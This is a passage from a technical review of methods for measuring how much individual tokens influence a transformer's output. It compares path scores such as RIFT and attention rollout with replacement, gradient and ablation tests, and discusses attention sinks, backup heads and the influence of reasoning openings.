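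The experiment covers a narrow range of uses. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. The Wikipedia results include only questions the models answered correctly. Longer paths are most likely to matter in tasks that combine several facts, but only 34 prompts required two steps. In those prompts, the relevant records came just before the question, which is why distance did unusually well.

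### Comparing the scoring rules

After the main test, Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with other scores on the same prompts. One was the largest attention weight from the answer position to the token across all layers.

| Score | Datasets in which RIFT was clearly better | Difference in those datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Widest path | 5 of 9 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Multiplicative path | 7 of 9 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
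| Strongest attention weight | 8 of 9 | 0.05 to 0.20 |

The widest-path score gives the most direct evidence on whether path length matters, because it depends only on the weakest edge. Ten hops with a weight of 0.1 each count as much as one such hop. The score still tied with RIFT on four datasets and was close behind on the others, so the number of hops seems to add little once the weakest edge is known. The multiplicative score, which falls with every hop, predicted the effects less well.

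This comparison doesn't isolate whether hops should count, because the rules also treat residual steps differently. Suppose one token gives itself 0.2 of its attention in each layer and another gives itself 0.05. Their residual steps then have weights of 0.6 and 0.525. After 20 such steps, the first token's product is about 14 times as large, even if the answer position attends equally to both. In RIFT, the same difference lowers the first token's resistance by only about 5 units, while a single hop with an attention weight of 0.05 adds 40. The multiplicative score may therefore do worse because it depends too much on how strongly tokens attend to themselves. Jin and colleagues also argue that multiplication penalises weak edges less severely. Halving an edge weight from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 50 to a path's resistance, whereas halving any edge weight halves the product.

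### One hop to the answer

In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the dataset, the best path from the token that held the answer had a single hop. It stayed at the token's position for many layers, moved to the answer position and remained there. In the synthetic tasks, 87 percent of the hops in the Qwen3 models took place in a single layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Llama 3.2's hops were more spread out, with about half in layer 16 of 28. The models may read out the answer in these layers, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this by intervening on them.

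The scoring rule partly explains the high percentage. A two-hop path with equal hops wins only if each hop has about twice the attention weight of the direct hop. The percentage also covers only one of the twelve scored tokens. The influence of a key such as "river" might pass through "M", but Jin and colleagues don't report how many hops the best paths from such tokens had. Such indirect paths could help explain why RIFT predicts better than the strongest attention weight, which covers only direct hops to the answer.

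There is independent evidence that models copy answers directly from distant positions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked models to repeat it. They counted how often each head attended most strongly to the token the model was about to write. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads did this for more than a tenth of the tokens. Disabling the 50 heads that did it most lowered every model's retrieval score below 50 percent, while disabling random heads had much less effect. These texts were far longer than those in the RIFT experiment, so direct hops remain important at greater distances.

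RIFT should still detect such heads, although it averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer. If one head out of 16 gives all its attention to a token and the others give it none, the average is about 0.06 and the hop has a length of 32. For a token with an average weight of 0.001, the length is 2,000.

Experiments on related models also locate retrieval in a few layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B uses labelled examples in its prompt. Heads in this model share their keys and values in groups, and 3 of the 72 groups in layers 21 to 29 carried about half of a label's effect. One group in layer 24 carried a quarter of the effect, and that layer is close to the one RIFT identifies in a version of the same model. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cut off Qwen3.5-9B after each of its 32 layers in turn and tested whether it could look up a value in a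 list of eight. This ability appeared abruptly once layer 19 was included. Neither experiment confirms the layers RIFT identifies, since the tasks differ and Qwen3.5-9B uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. A direct test would block the answer position's attention to the relevant letter in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and check whether the answer changes.

### The strongest paths in BERT

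Gradients can also identify a single path, and they account for the value matrices and feed-forward blocks that attention weights leave out. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) multiplied the derivatives along each path and searched for the strongest one, choosing in each layer the position through which most of a word's influence passed. In a six-layer BERT that had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", the subject's influence typically stayed at its own position until the last layer, where it moved to the verb's position.

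In the grammar tasks, the path chosen for each word accounted for an average of only 22 to 33 percent of the influence of the words that favoured the correct answer. In a 12-layer BERT that judged the sentiment of film reviews, the figure was 7 percent. The larger model may explain some of this difference, but sentiment also depends on a more varied mixture of words. RIFT's results on retrieval tasks may therefore not apply to tasks in which many words each contribute a little.

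A small share of the influence was nevertheless enough to produce the right answer. Lu and colleagues kept only the states on the chosen paths and set all others to zero, and the model still got 96 to 100 percent of the grammar examples right. When they instead kept the paths with the largest products of attention weights, accuracy was between 49 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first result somewhat overstates how well the chosen paths work, because the researchers kept only paths from words that favoured the correct answer. In one task, the reduced model was more accurate than the complete one, at 99 percent compared with 73.

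Their search doesn't always find the strongest path. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) solved this by changing the algorithm that computes gradients. The usual algorithm adds up the contributions of all paths, while the modified one keeps the largest at each step, much as RIFT keeps the smallest resistance. In a six-layer BERT tested on 670 sentences, the strongest path from the subject again ran mostly through residual connections until the last layer, where it went entirely through attention.

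In that layer, 76 percent of the gradient on the subject's path went through the key vectors, which determine how much attention a position receives, rather than the value vectors, which contain the information that attention moves. The subject therefore seems to act mainly by changing which positions the model attends to. RIFT holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't represent this effect directly.

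RIFT may still detect some of these effects through attention between positions. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) describes how newer models find a value by matching a query to information from the token just before the value. That information must first move to the value's position and become part of its key. In "river: M", replacing "river" could stop the model from finding "M", even if none of the content of "river" reaches the answer. RIFT would give "river" a high score if "M" attended strongly to it and the answer position attended strongly to "M".

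### Whether one path can be enough

Nobody has proved that a single path should predict influence. If attention stayed fixed and only averaged vectors, a token's influence would equal its rollout score. In the example network, RIFT would then leave out the two-hop paths, which make up two thirds of *s*'s score. Jin and colleagues suggest that in trained models the relevant content travels along a few strong paths, and that the many weak ones mostly add a positional effect.

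Another possibility is that strong attention marks the token a model is looking for, whichever paths carry that token's influence. The best path could then predict the effect of replacing a token without being necessary for that effect. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives an example from a vision-language model that had to find a shape named in its instructions and report a letter from the image. The model kept its answer in 99.7 percent of cases when the answer position could not attend to the shape's name, and in 90.6 percent when only the tokens in between could not. When no later token could attend to the name, it kept its answer in only 25.3 percent. The name's influence could therefore reach the answer either directly or through the tokens in between.

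Tokens in between can matter even when they don't hold a copy of the content. In Qwen3-8B, *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that two groups of layers in the second half of the network were enough to extract a name from the context. But blocking other tokens' attention to the name affected whether later tokens could copy it, even though those tokens generally didn't store the name. A direct path with a high score can therefore depend on attention elsewhere in the text.

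Models also have alternative paths within a single position. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a minimal set of layers that must process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before a model can state the person's mother tongue. For about 80 percent of the facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had a second set of layers that worked, though it is unclear whether the models normally use it. In 44.5 percent of cases, Llama needed states from earlier layers at the name's position in addition to the finished state there. The name's influence then leaves that position in more than one layer, which a path with a single hop can't represent.

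Several methods keep a small set of edges instead of a single path. Ferrando and Voita extract the most important edges for each prediction. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) ranks edges by their attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, then switches off the selected edges and compares the damage with that from ten random sets of the same size. The same test could show whether the paths that RIFT finds carry the influence it predicts. The replacement experiment can't show this, because replacing a token changes what travels along all of its paths.

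## How path length should count when judging influence

The widest-path score ignores the number of hops, yet it predicts influence almost as well as RIFT. That is a good reason to look again at the argument for discounting long paths, which runs like this:

1. Every hop on a long path mixes a token's information with information from other tokens.
2. Mixing removes the token's identity.
3. A token whose identity has gone from a state has little influence through that state.
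4. A path should therefore count for less the more hops it has.

Hops mix tokens, although a head that puts almost all its weight on one position mixes very little. Mixing alone doesn't remove a token's identity, since a linear decoder could still identify most of the tokens in BERT's heavily mixed last layer. A token can have influence even when it isn't readable, as when a model continues correctly from "northeastern" although a probe can no longer detect the piece "astern". Even if every long path were weak, the combined influence of a token's many weak paths could be greater than that of a single strong path.

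An extra hop still weakens a single path when attention is fixed. But the edge weights already reflect this, so a separate penalty for each hop would count it twice.

### Influence as the result of an intervention

Whether a discount is right also depends on what the score should predict. Influence is the change in the output when someone changes a token. If *m* is the quantity of interest, such as the answer's lead over a particular wrong answer, then

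influence of a token = | *m*(original text) − *m*(text with the token changed) |

Replacing a token with another of the same kind keeps the text ordinary and leaves every other token in place, but the result depends on the substitute. Deleting the token needs no substitute, but all later tokens move up one place and two separated tokens become adjacent. Setting its embedding to zero avoids the shift but gives the model an input unlike anything in training. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the embedding, for all tokens in one backward pass, but the embeddings of real words differ by more than that. Blocking an attention edge leaves the text unchanged and cuts a single connection, but the softmax then redistributes the freed weight to other positions, and the token can still have an effect along other paths.

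These methods can disagree about the same token. Take the text "river river M stone K river", in which a typing error has doubled the first key and the model should continue with "M". Elhage and colleagues describe how small models do such tasks using an induction head. In the first layer, a head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "M" records that "river" came before. In the second layer, the induction head at the last "river" attends to a position with that record and copies the token there.

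To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the induction head chooses only between the two letters. A match gives a score of 10 and a mismatch gives 0, so the weight on "M" is 0.99995. Let *m* be the weight on "M" minus the weight on "K". These are the results for the second "river":

| Intervention | Change in *m* |
|---|---|
| Replace it with "lake" | 1.00 |
| Delete it | 0 |
| Estimate the replacement from the gradient | 0.0009 |
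| Block the answer position's attention to it | 0 |

The replacement destroys the match, so the head can no longer distinguish the letters. Deletion has no effect because the other "river" moves next to "M". The gradient is close to zero because the softmax is almost flat when one score is far ahead. Elhage and colleagues warn of this case, in which an induction head's near-total attention to one token hides the role of the token before it. Blocking the answer position's attention to "river" fails because that position doesn't get information from "river" directly. If we block the attention of "M" to "river" in the first layer, the result depends on where the freed weight goes, and the match survives if it moves to the other "river".

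Each of these results is correct for its own question. An auditor usually wants to know whether a different word in the text would have changed the answer, and replacing the word comes closest to testing that.

The disagreement also occurs in trained models. On the synthetic prompts of Jin and colleagues, the gradient multiplied by the input embedding correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.33) with the effect of replacing tokens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real swaps of internal states in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods gave almost identical rankings (rank correlation 0.97). In π0.5, the type of change with the largest positive estimate had a negative effect when the states were actually swapped.

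### Four rules and an induction head

We can score a token's influence in at least four ways. We can multiply the weights along the best path and halve the result for every hop, add up the contributions of all paths, use the weight of the weakest edge on the best path, or ignore paths, replace the token and measure how the output changes.

Suppose that, averaged over heads, "M" gives 0.9 of its attention to "river" in the first layer of a two-layer model. In the second, the answer position gives 0.5 to "M", 0.4 to the special token at the start of the text and 0.01 directly to "river". Residual steps pass everything on. The three path rules then give these scores:

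| Rule | "river" | Start token |
|---|---|---|
| Product of weights, halved for each hop | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| All paths added up | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weakest edge of the best path | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Only the rule with the hop discount ranks the start token above the word that decides the answer. But two composed hops can be as reliable as one. Elhage and colleagues fed their model a sequence of random tokens three times, so that ordinary word statistics were no help, and the induction heads, which rely on two composed hops, still found the right positions.

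The other two path rules give the right order, but for a questionable reason. The induction head copies "M", and "river" only helps determine where the head attends, yet both rules count 0.9 × 0.5 as the share of "river" that reaches the answer.

Elhage and colleagues tested how much the content that passes through two heads matters to a two-layer model's predictions. They recorded the model's attention patterns, ran it again with those patterns fixed, and removed everything that had passed through heads in both layers. The model's prediction loss changed little, but they expect such content to matter more in larger models. A later correction to their article reports more interaction between heads than they first saw. Two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so their match can depend on more than one preceding word.

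### A strong hop that carries almost nothing

The start token in the table is a typical attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite having little meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80 percent of Llama 3.1 405B's attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is useful to the head. The head can put that weight on a token with a very short value vector and add little to the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that when a head gives all its weight to the sink, its output is the sink's value vector, so the head adds nothing only if that vector is zero. The same paper describes a single head trained to return zero for flagged tokens and reproduce all others. The head learned to direct attention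 from the flagged tokens to one position, whose value vector had shrunk almost to zero.

In trained language models, the sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, according to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026). A sink that receives 0.8 of a head's attention can therefore contribute less than a word that receives 0.1. All three path rules would rank the sink far ahead if they used raw attention weights. No hop discount can correct this, because the sink is one hop away. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector corrects most of the error.

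The sink also limits how much the other tokens affect one another. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much more when they had removed the start token. A head with 0.8 of its weight on the sink leaves 0.2 for the rest of the text, so without the sink the other weights become five times as large on average. Deleting the sink therefore has a large effect even though the sink passes on hardly any content. For that reason, replacing a token is a better test of its influence than deleting it, and the effect of deletion is a poor reason to list the start token among the words behind an answer.

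Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. If that work is right, the length of the sink's value vector understates its role.

### A name absorbed into its last token

When a model has combined "Star" and "Wars" into one item at the position of "Wars", later layers can get the whole name from there. "Wars" then reaches the answer in one hop, while "Star" takes two. Suppose the hop from "Star" to "Wars" has a weight of 0.3 and the hop from "Wars" to the answer has a weight of 0.2. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.06 for "Star" and 0.2 for "Wars". With the extra halving for each hop, the scores are 0.015 and 0.1.

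But replacing "Star" with "Trade" changes the subject of the sentence, and may well change the answer as much as replacing "Wars" does. The weakest-edge rule gives both tokens 0.2, which seems fairer, but they tie only because the early hop is the stronger one. If the early hop had a weight of 0.1, "Star" would again score half as much as "Wars". Adding up all paths raises the score for "Star" only if several middle positions carry its information to the answer.

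Intervening on one token at a time can also overcount influence. If replacing either token alone is enough to destroy the name, each replacement may lower the answer's lead by 4, and replacing both may also lower it by 4. Adding the two separate effects would count the name twice. It makes more sense to measure the effect of the whole name, but neither path scores nor single-token replacements can identify on their own which tokens to group.

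### Backup components

Cutting the path with the highest score may not reliably show its influence, because other parts of the model can compensate. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains that three heads are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. When researchers disable them, some backup heads attend to the name more and increase its score. Other heads, which normally push the name's score down, attend to it less and suppress it less.

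*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for this compensation across a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and found it for many heads in the later layers, though it was incomplete. If a head adds 2 to the correct token's score and disabling it lowers the score by only 1.5, the rest of the model has made up 0.5. Judging the head by that drop would underestimate its contribution by a quarter.

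Whether backup heads respond depends on how much one removes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M one at a time, and the backup heads responded more as the retrieval heads contributed less. When the same study removed only what the retrieval heads send directly to selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded, and the heads that suppress copying contributed more. The result of cutting one path therefore doesn't predict the result of disabling a whole head, or vice versa.

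It is tempting to think of backups as spare parts that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are at work all the time. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually, on a scale λ that is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when its signal is reversed. Of 81 later components that these neurons could reach, 68 responded along a straight line:

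contribution = constant + γ × λ

For 52 of them γ was negative, so they oppose the main neurons in the normal run. Weakening the main signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. A component that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then risen. The test covers a single task with one-token answers, so the result may not apply to every backup component.

The same scale shows a weakness of standard ablations. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false twin. Setting it to the average, 2, removes the distinction (λ = 0). Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, which is twice as far from the average as a complete reversal. Zeroing this neuron therefore does far more than remove its signal, and how much more varies between statements.

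Swapping in a value from another run can also give a different verdict from removal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that swapping any one component can flip a decision even when removing any one component does not. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. Removing either leaves −0.5, so the decision doesn't change. Replacing either with a value of +1 from another run gives +0.5, which flips the decision. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also notes that a swap can change a response that other components preserve after a removal.

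None of this is a serious problem when we replace a token in the input, because the main heads and their backups all receive the changed text. A backup can't restore the replaced name unless it also appears elsewhere in the text, which is one more reason to replace all mentions together.

### Influence through generated text

So far, all four rules have scored a token's effect on one prediction. To write a long answer, a model makes a new prediction for each token and adds that token to its input. An early token can then influence the rest of the answer directly, because later positions attend to it, or indirectly, because it changes which tokens the model writes next. The layered graph has no edges for the indirect effect, which passes from one run of the model to the next through the chosen token. That token enters the next run at the bottom of the network.

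*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two effects for the first token of a model's reasoning. It used three models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, these models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" is much longer on average, even when the researchers choose the opening word themselves.

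The obvious explanation is that "Okay" leads to a more rambling first paragraph, which leads to more rambling. To test it, Liu and colleagues took finished reasoning texts, replaced only the first token, kept the following 199 tokens exactly as they were, and let the model continue. These are the average numbers of tokens that followed when they replaced a long opening with a short one:

| Model | Original opening | "To" | "First" |
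|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

So replacing a single word 200 tokens back shortened the remaining reasoning by roughly half or more, with every word in between unchanged. Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points, so the edit is unlikely to have simply confused the models. The reverse replacement lengthened the reasoning from 48 to 510 tokens in the smallest model, but only from 43 to 75 in the 7-billion-parameter one. On programming tasks, a short opening had a much weaker effect, a reduction of 5 to 13 percent.

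The words in between probably also carry part of the effect. In the smallest model, replacing the opening with "To" cut the remaining length by 83 percent when the researchers kept 50 tokens in total, and by 71 percent when they kept 200. But a direct effect that fades with distance would produce the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions at every position under the openings "First" and "Okay", with the rest of the text identical. The 10 percent of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total difference. These positions also tended to give the first token more attention than other positions did, though the correlation was moderate (0.32 to 0.40).

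Two further experiments show how the influence continues. Blocking attention to the first token at the sensitive positions, in all layers and heads, reduced the difference in length between the two openings by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, despite far more interventions. In the other experiment, the model kept its own opening but, at the sensitive positions, chose its next word from the predictions it would have made under the other opening. When the model opened with "First" but made these choices as if it had opened with "Okay", its reasoning became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The reverse shortened it by 53 to 90 percent.

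The first token seems to act through attention at a few positions, and the words the model chooses there carry the effect further. The researchers tested these sensitive positions only as a group, so we don't know which positions matter most. The three models also share one teacher, so other models may not behave the same way.

No path rule measures all of this influence. A hop discount doesn't work for an effect that passes through a word the model chose, because that path has no defined length. An all-path or weakest-edge score can rank the first token's influence on one prediction, but the length of the reasoning depends on hundreds of predictions, most of which the first token hardly affects. Averaging the scores over all of them could easily hide the few predictions that matter.

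We can measure a token's influence by replacing it, provided we decide what to hold fixed. Replacing the token and letting the model rewrite everything after it gives the total effect. Replacing it but keeping the text already written gives the part of the effect that doesn't pass through that text. Both measurements need several samples, because a model that picks words at random can write a different answer even when the token is unchanged.

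### Average influence and the influence of one token

Two sets of results on rollout seem to conflict. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that rollout with a measured attention share closely matches influence in real models. Jin and colleagues found that rollout ranks the tokens of a prompt poorly. The two teams tested different versions of rollout against different kinds of influence:

| | Herasimchyk and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
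|---|---|---|
| Change to a token | A tiny change in its embedding, or setting it to zero | Another token of the same kind |
| What they compared | Average influence of each position over many texts | Twelve tokens within one prompt |
| Rollout with a fixed half share | Poor match (mean error 0.60) | Poor ranking (correlation at most 0.37) |
| Rollout with a measured share | Good match (mean error 0.09) | Not tested |

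The standard half-and-half version did badly in both studies. The adjusted version did well, but only at predicting averages.

An average over texts removes most of what makes one word more important than another. We can write the influence of the token at position *j* in text *x* as

influence(*x*, *j*) = average for position *j* + deviation for this text

Suppose each text contains one relevant record at a random place. The record's tokens have an effect of 5, all other tokens have an effect of 0.05, and every effect is 20 percent larger in the first half of the text. The average profile is then 20 percent higher in the first half, and a score based only on that difference will match it perfectly. But in a single text, the relevant tokens have about a hundred times the effect of their neighbours, and the same score can't distinguish them.

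Jin and colleagues' prompts resemble this case. In each of their datasets, the correlation between a token's effect and its closeness to the answer was between −0.19 and 0.12.

Averaging also makes the choice of intervention less important. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared average profiles from gradients with those from setting embeddings to zero, and found that they differed by only 0.06 on average, or about 15 positions in a text of 256 tokens. In the other study, gradients and replacements agreed poorly for single tokens. The two studies used different models and tasks, but we should expect this contrast if most of the disagreement comes from particular words and cancels out over many texts.

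A profile averaged over all words can hide differences between types of word. When Rahimi and colleagues split their profiles by word type in four models, function words such as "the" and "of" had more of their importance near the end of the text than content words did, and less near the beginning.

A rollout that uses measured shares and a single text's own attention weights might rank tokens better than the standard version. The version for ALiBi models can't do this because it leaves out the text's content. For models with rotary embeddings, someone would have to test this.

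### A procedure for judging influence

Skipping path scores is often simplest for a single short prompt. Jin and colleagues measured replacement effects by running the model once per token, which took 4.4 seconds per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds for Llama 3.2 on one graphics card. Path scores become useful with thousands of prompts, or with a text so long that one run per token takes too much computation.

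Path scores are most useful for picking candidate tokens. In the synthetic tasks, a randomly chosen relevant token had a higher RIFT score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one 95 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 58 to 73 percent for rollout. Path scores can also help identify which layer to examine, and the adjusted rollout can describe how a model generally treats early and late positions. Path scores are much weaker at showing whether a word favoured the answer or worked against it. When Jin and colleagues took the direction of each effect into account, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47, and none of the standard scores had a correlation above 0.20.

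A careful check could go as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain, for example the answer's lead over a specific alternative, and the kind of change that matters. For most audits this is replacement by a plausible word.
2. Rank the tokens with a single-path score. Add no penalty for hops. If sinks appear near the top, weight the attention by the length of the value vectors.
3. Replace each of the highest-ranked tokens at least twice, with different substitutes. Treat names as units and change repeated facts everywhere at once.
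4. Replace a random sample of low-ranked tokens as well, because a path score can miss words that act by redirecting attention.
5. If the model wrote a long answer, measure the effect both with its earlier words fixed and with the answer written afresh, using several samples for each.

Claims that a passage caused an answer, had no effect on it, or affected it in a particular direction all require an intervention. In a text of 10,000 tokens, testing 50 candidates and 50 random tokens with two substitutes each takes 200 runs, compared with 20,000 to test every token. The random sample shows how often the ranking misses an influential token, though it won't prove that all the untested tokens have no influence.

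To test a claim about the path itself, we also have to block its edges and compare the effect with that of blocking random edges. If replacing the token changes the answer but blocking the path doesn't, the token influences the answer through another path.
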